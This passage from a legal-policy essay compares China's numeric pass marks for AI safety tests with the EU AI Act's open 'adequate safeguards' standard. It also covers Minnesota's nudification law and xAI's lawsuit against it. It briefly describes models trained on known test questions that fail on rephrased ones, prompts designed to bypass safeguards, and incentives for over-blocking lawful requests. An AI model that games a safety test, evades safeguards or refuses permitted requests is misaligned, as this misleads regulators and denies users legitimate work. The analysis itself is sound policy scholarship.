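Other EU duties are about what the provider does, such as reporting a serious incident within the deadline or assessing a new feature before launch. Testing a model's answers cannot show whether the provider has met these duties.

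### Training to the test

With a pass mark, a provider knows before launch what it has to achieve, and an auditor can repeat the test and compare the result with the provider's report. The EU's requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards offers neither advantage, though testing is not the only consideration in choosing between precise rules and open standards.

The disadvantage is that a provider can train its model on the test. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Where it describes this bank and the test bank, it does not require their questions to differ. A model could learn to handle 2,000 known questions but fail when users phrase the same requests differently.

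*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in small models. Ordinary safety training made the models' answers safer but did not reliably make them better at judging whether an answer was safe. One model became steadily worse at this, and another remained close to random guessing. The study treated Llama Guard's verdicts as correct, so it measured agreement with one industry classifier rather than with the law. Training models to judge their own answers made them more resistant to unfamiliar attempts to bypass their safeguards.

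A regulator could respond by keeping the questions secret. For its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and reserves another 12,000 for the official test. This makes memorising the answers much harder, but the hidden prompts still resemble the practice ones, and attackers look for prompts that don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts were designed to bypass its safeguards. A test would therefore need an adversarial part that is updated as attackers change their methods.

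Pass marks also go out of date. China kept the same three in 2025 as in 2024, although models had changed considerably. The monthly updates cover the test questions, but not the list of risks or the required percentage. A standards body can revise these faster than a parliament can amend a law, especially if they are in an appendix, so this is a weaker objection to a technical standard than it would be to an article of the AI Act.

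An EU regulator could adopt the method without the political entries, but 90% would be far too low for child abuse images. A stricter pass mark requires a much larger test. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent attempts, the regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 attempts with no failures. Showing that fewer than one in a million fails would take about three million. Angell and colleagues graded that many answers per model, so a test of this size is possible for text. But such a test needs an automated judge, whose error rate could easily exceed one in a million.

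## Why the standard is hard to write into law

Under China's pass mark, a provider knows exactly what it has to achieve, but its model can pass even if it fails completely on ethnic hatred. The EU's requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards avoids this problem but leaves providers unsure what they must do. Lawyers call the Chinese type of provision a rule, like a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the European type a standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

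### What precision costs

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver distinguished three qualities that people tend to group together as precision. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it to their own case without much effort, and congruent if it covers the conduct the legislator intended and nothing else.

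Diver's example was a retirement rule for airline pilots. A ban on flying after the age of 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some fit pilots and lets some unfit ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk is congruent, but pilots cannot tell from the wording whether it applies to them. A table covering every combination of age, blood pressure and experience might be both transparent and congruent, but hardly anyone could use it.

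In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, wrote that a legislator works out the details of a rule before people act, while a court or authority works out the details of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, because everyone affected has to predict what a court will decide. The case for a rule gets stronger the more often the same question comes up.

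One such question is how often an image editor may fail before its safeguards against nudes count as inadequate. Suppose that developing a test with a fixed limit costs $R$. The limit saves each of $N$ providers an amount $s$ in legal advice and experiments, and it saves the authorities an amount $k$ in each of $K$ cases. The rule is cheaper overall if

$$Ns + Kk > R.$$

If the test costs €4 million and saves €40,000 per provider and €100,000 in each of 10 cases (all invented figures), the rule saves money overall once there are more than 75 providers. The EU market probably has more image editors than that, so a rule is better by Kaplow's argument. But if new tricks make the test worthless after a year, the savings have to cover the €4 million within that year. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a badly chosen limit would do. For a question that few providers will face, such as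 one about simulating surgery on an unconscious patient, it is cheaper to wait for a court to decide.

From Kaplow's argument alone, one would expect legislators to have written more rules about unsafe output than they have. Five other arguments help explain why they so often use standards instead, and why those standards also cause problems.

### Harm depends on context

Whether an output does harm often depends on who asked for it, whom it shows and what happens to it next. No legislator can list all of these circumstances. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a toy car or a pair of roller skates is debatable. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, a feature Hart called open texture.

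Better drafting cannot remove the fringe of unclear cases, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts. Since they never thought about the toy car, they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's fun.

Suppose a museum uses an image model to reconstruct the missing half of a torn 1920s photograph of a famous nude dancer. The result is realistic, the dancer is identifiable, and the picture shows more of her body than the surviving half did. She died decades ago and cannot consent. The EU's ban on intimate images, read literally, could apply unless it excludes dead people, as the GDPR does. Legislators who had Grok in mind probably never considered whether the ban should cover a case like this.

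Hart also thought that most cases fall within the core, and a legislator can simply ban the core. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to generate realistic images of child sexual abuse, so a ban on them needs few exceptions. This approach works well for that category but for few others. The legality of an adult nude depends on consent, which the picture does not show, and the danger of stating a lethal dose depends on the reader. For such content, a legislator must either accept many wrong results or use a word like "reasonable" and let somebody else consider the context.

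### No model has a perfect record

Every tested model sometimes produces unsafe output, so even the most careful provider of a popular service would eventually breach a duty of result, which would require it to prevent all such output. On this argument, the law can only require providers to make an effort to prevent it.

Product liability, however, doesn't allow that excuse. A brewery has to pay when one of its bottles explodes, but it can buy insurance, raise its prices or switch to cans. An image service can similarly stop accepting photographs of people, so it could meet a duty of result, though doing so would be expensive.

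How reasonable this is depends on the size of the penalty. A brewery pays roughly the cost of the damage it caused. If a provider's penalties match the harm, it has a reason to keep improving its filter as long as each extra euro spent prevents more than a euro of harm. If the penalties are a hundred times the harm, the provider has a reason to withdraw features that do far more good than harm.

A 2026 Minnesota law allows a penalty of up to $500,000 for each prohibited use of an undressing tool. A provider that handles 100,000 requests a day from users in Minnesota and fails on one of them would face penalties of up to $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year. A duty of result therefore suits compensation better than large fixed penalties.

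A duty of means is politically difficult to make precise. Legislators would have to state how many abuse images they would tolerate, and few politicians would want to vote for any number except zero. They can avoid setting a number by using the word "adequate".

### The companies know the techniques best

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and any safeguard it had prescribed then would probably be out of date now. Recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 amendment therefore refers to the state of the art. But a handful of large companies employ many of the people who know what the best safeguards can do, and those companies decide what to publish. As a result, they largely set the standard by which authorities judge them.

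Courts have dealt with this problem before. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. The court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution.

In its 1978 Kalkar decision about a nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a related distinction between the generally recognised rules of technology, which follow what most practitioners do, and the state of the art, which follows the most advanced methods. The court accepted laws that refer to such open standards because they let protection keep up with knowledge. Recital 12 also goes beyond common practice, since the safeguards must demonstrably work.

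However, a judge in 1932 could easily find out what a radio cost and what it did. An authority can't tell whether an AI provider could have halved its failures without blocking more lawful requests unless it has test results, which providers rarely publish. It can demand them in an investigation, but that happens long after the provider chose its safeguards.

Smaller providers have the opposite worry, that they will be expected to match the leading laboratories' safeguards, which they may not be able to afford. They can point out that recital 12 requires only measures that are reasonable for the specific system. If authorities accept this too readily, the person in the picture will be less protected when the image is made on a small website than on a large one.

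### Fines require foreseeable rules

Under the EU principle of legal certainty, people must be able to find out what the law requires of them before an authority punishes them. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies the same idea to criminal penalties, and according to recital 15 of the amendment, penalties for breaching the ban may be criminal in nature. A provider facing a fine of €35 million could argue that it could not foresee from the words "reproducible" and "adequate" what was forbidden.

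European courts have been fairly tolerant of vague wording in laws. French courts convicted a supermarket manager of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacies could sell. The legal definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases, but in *Cantoni v. France* (1996) the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, partly because a professional trader can be expected to take legal advice.

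In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that required penalties for pollution caused by "serious negligence". The Court of Justice upheld the directive because the concept was already established in national legal systems. In *Rosneft* (2017), the Court accepted that member states could penalise breaches of EU sanctions even though courts might have to clarify the wording gradually.

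A challenge to the AI Act's ban as a whole would probably fail for the same reasons. The comparison with negligence is weaker for individual phrases, because judges have long applied negligence but no court has yet interpreted "reproducible outcome". The first provider fined over a borderline system, such as one whose filter failed once in 5,000 attempts, would have a reasonable argument that it could not have known the ban covered its system.

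Supporters of the ban reply that providers had even less guidance before. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on it, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty", since undressing apps fell under a mixture of rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platforms. Recital 11 likewise presents the ban as a way to clarify the law. This argument is convincing for dedicated undressing apps, whose providers now know that the apps are illegal, but less convincing for general image editors.

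### Doubt encourages over-blocking

A provider that doesn't know where the line is can protect itself by staying well away from it. Suppose a picture earns the provider an amount $b$, and that an objection from the authorities would cost it $F$ in fines and legal fees. If $p$ is the chance of an objection, blocking is the better choice for the provider whenever

$$p > \frac{b}{F}.$$

If a picture earns the provider one cent and an objection costs it €1,000, the provider has a financial reason to block the picture whenever the chance of an objection is above one in 100,000. This calculation leaves out the loss to a life-drawing teacher or a breast cancer charity whose lawful request the provider refuses.

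The legal scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that an uncertain standard can also lead firms to take too little care, for example if they are unlikely to be caught. The undressing sites that stayed online after the EU's ban took effect may be a case of this. Uncertainty may therefore lead large, visible companies to block too much and small, anonymous ones to block nothing.

EU law also sets some limits on over-blocking. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in practice requires large platforms to filter uploads, but stressed that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. But the copyright directive expressly forbids blocking lawful uploads and gives users a way to complain. The AI Act's ban contains neither safeguard, so a court would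 have to derive similar limits from the Charter.

Refusing a prompt usually burdens expression less than blocking an upload does. Blocking an upload suppresses something the user has already made, while a user whose prompt is refused can still draw the picture or use other software. The burden is not smaller for people who lack the skill or money to make the picture another way.

### Minnesota's attempt at a precise definition

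The Minnesota Legislature left out most of the open-ended terms in *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026. The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video, or doing it for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an identifiable person's intimate part that the original did not show. The definition covers only results so realistic that "a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs" to that person.

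The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". People depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages and for punitive damages. The text does not mention consent, intent, knowledge or the quality of the provider's safeguards, so it imposes a duty of result.

House File 1606 takes its meaning of "intimate part" from an older definition in the sexual assault law in the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast of a human being. That law also covers touching through clothes, so the definition does not distinguish between bare and covered skin. It does not distinguish between men and women either. In a law about pictures, the definition could cover an AI image that replaces a man's suit with swimming trunks.

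xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The company accepted that Minnesota "likely has a compelling interest" in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. But it objected that the law punishes AI platforms for helping users create a large amount of protected speech, according to MPR News (2026). Its complaint includes satirical pictures of President Trump in scant clothing and of Musk himself. xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, as TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports.

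The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It therefore argues that courts should apply a moderately strict test rather than the very strict one for restrictions on content. Under the stricter test, a law must be the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. The state believes its law passes either test.

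On the main points about breadth, the two sides argue as follows:

| xAI's objection | Minnesota's reply |
|---|---|
| The law covers pictures without nudity | A swimmer chooses to appear in trunks, but someone photographed fully dressed has not |
| It has no exception for satire, art, science or medicine | People can still make such pictures with tools that require skill, and obvious parody is not realistic enough to be covered |
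| It bans pictures that the person agreed to | A consenting adult can take an ordinary nude photograph |
| It punishes providers that forbid and combat misuse | xAI can identify misuse but has not stopped it, and can switch off the feature |
| Existing laws already punish people who spread such images | The harm starts when the picture is made, and many victims never learn who made it |

The state's case is strongest on the last point. In its own complaint, xAI refers to more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2026 and 50,000 suspended accounts. These figures suggest that existing laws have not been enough.

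Its reply on satire is weaker because the two parts contradict each other. If users have to make a picture of a shirtless politician in Photoshop, the AI version must be illegal, but if parody is exempt, the AI version is legal. The definition also depends on whether the body part looks real, not on whether anyone believes the scene took place. A picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers, one of xAI's examples, can be an obvious joke and still show chests that look real.

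Even this law contains an open-ended term. It exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". The exemption is evidently meant for programs like Photoshop, but xAI could argue that it also covers a chatbot whose safeguards only a skilled person can get around. If a court agreed, the quality of the safeguards would matter after all, and judges would have to decide how much skill is "substantial".

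Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University called Minnesota's synthetic nudes law "ridiculously unconstitutional" in Indicator's *Musk sues Minnesota over synthetic nudes law*. Her examples of people with lawful uses include transgender people who want to see what their body might look like after transition, and sex workers who have shared AI-generated nudes of themselves. She suggested limiting the law to images made without consent, adding requirements of knowledge and intent, and exempting protected speech. Minnesota's revenge pornography law has these limits, and she thinks that is why it survived a constitutional challenge. James Grimmelmann of Cornell Tech thought Minnesota had a plausible case for a broad ban but found xAI's arguments stronger the more he read.

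Indicator's own writer thought the lawful uses were rare and worried that protecting them could undermine a law against tools that are almost always used for abuse. The proportion of lawful uses matters legally because xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it against the company, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

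Neither side has good figures for Grok. Indicator reports that the research group AI Forensics set up a fake image generator on Hugging Face and received about 1,000 requests. Of these, 60.6% were for nonconsensual nude deepfakes, and the rest were for something else.

The law also appears to have changed what users could do. xAI said it had "no practical choice but to restrict" its image-editing features, and Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the first major ruling. How much of this is over-blocking depends on which edits Grok now refuses.

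On 4 September, federal judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend the law. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, but did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The US Justice Department had supported xAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

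In the latest ruling, on 2 October, a federal appeals court instead put the law on hold while it considers xAI's appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it is little guide to whether the definition is too broad. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle whether an AI company must know about or intend a violation before a state can hold it liable.

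### Criticism and defence of the EU wording

The EU's ban is narrower than Minnesota's law in most of the ways xAI criticises. It covers only pictures that show bare intimate parts or sexual activity, exempts those made with consent, and lets providers of general tools comply by using reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 14 relies on these limits when it describes the ban as "closely tailored" and a proportionate restriction on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. This is the legislators' own assessment, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

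The claim is convincing on consent but less so on satire. Recital 12 exempts cartoons and unrealistic artistic nudes, but not realistic political satire. An artist who uses AI to show a president as the naked emperor of the fairy tale would probably breach the ban if the body looks real. A picture of the sumo wrestlers from the front would be lawful, because bare male chests are not on the EU's list, but one from behind would not.

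In their April 2026 brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban mainly because sexual deepfakes are a form of violence against women and have a "silencing effect" that limits women's participation in democracy. Both the ban and the deepfakes can therefore limit free expression, since a politician may withdraw from public debate after someone publishes a fake nude of her. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also asked legislators to take care over liability and legitimate uses. The final text protects some of those uses, but it is unclear whether it protects the museum and the satirist.

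Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier, writing in Tech Policy Press in March 2026, described the Grok scandal as a crucial opportunity to test whether the EU's existing laws work. Legislators amended the AI Act without waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case against X, which is still open. If existing law is enough for large platforms, the new wording will have added uncertainty in their case for little benefit.

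In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights network EDRi and its partners accept that the harms are real and severe, but criticise legislators for adding the prohibitions to an amendment presented as technical simplification, even though the AI Act already has a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. A slower procedure might have produced clearer definitions, but it would also have left undressing apps without a specific ban for longer.

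### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

Legislators and authorities could make the standard clearer in several ways, which differ in who writes the details and how much legal protection they give:

| Remedy | Who writes the details | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Legislators, or an authority they empower | Binding |
| Safe harbour | Legislators, or an authority they empower | No fine for providers that meet set conditions |
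| Harmonised technical standard | European standards bodies | Authorities presume compliance until someone shows otherwise |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding on courts |
| Case-by-case enforcement | Authorities and courts | Binding on the parties, and a guide for others |

A numerical threshold would help most with foreseeability. It should limit wrongful refusals as well as failures, as China's test does. Legislators could let the Commission update the number, as they did with the computing threshold for the most capable models. But someone would still have to choose a tolerable number of abuse images and keep the test ahead of people who try to get around it.

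A safe harbour avoids some of this difficulty. Legislators could exempt a provider from fines for occasional failures if it passes an independent test every year and fixes reported weaknesses within a set time. Victims could still claim compensation where other laws allow it. Providers might stop improving once they met these conditions, so the protection should expire.

The AI Act already contains a small safe harbour for providers that test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by an authority. They cannot be fined for breaching the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, but supervised trials can accommodate only a small share of the market.

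Pfefferkorn's proposal to require knowledge or intent would also protect careful providers. California's AB 621 similarly makes companies liable if they knowingly supply services to undressing sites, according to Indicator. On its own, such a requirement gives companies a reason not to look for misuse. A duty to test the system would reduce this problem, because a provider that has seen the test results cannot claim ignorance.

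Technical standards would be more detailed than a law, but standards bodies rely heavily on experts from the companies concerned. These bodies can also be slow, and the standards for high-risk systems were late. The AI Act provides for harmonised standards on high-risk systems and general-purpose models but not on its prohibitions, so a standard for the ban on intimate images would not give providers the same legal protection as a harmonised standard.

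Guidelines are the quickest remedy, and the Commission could address cases such as the museum's photograph in its final version. They are non-binding but still have legal weight. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and cannot depart from them without good reason. A provider that followed the guidelines could therefore rely on them against the AI Office, though a court could still interpret the ban more strictly.

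An authority can enforce the standard case by case without any change to the text of the law. As Kaplow pointed out, a standard becomes more like a rule once a court has decided what it means, and later providers can rely on that decision. The first provider has no such decision to guide it, so in borderline cases an authority could begin with a small fine or accept a binding promise to improve the filter, and keep the largest fines for obvious ones.

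This also requires authorities that can act. Tech Policy Press reported that only eight member states had designated one before the ban took effect, and that those authorities had limited powers until national laws were in place. In Luxembourg, regulators could use data protection law against an undressing app that processed personal data, but could not yet enforce the AI Act.
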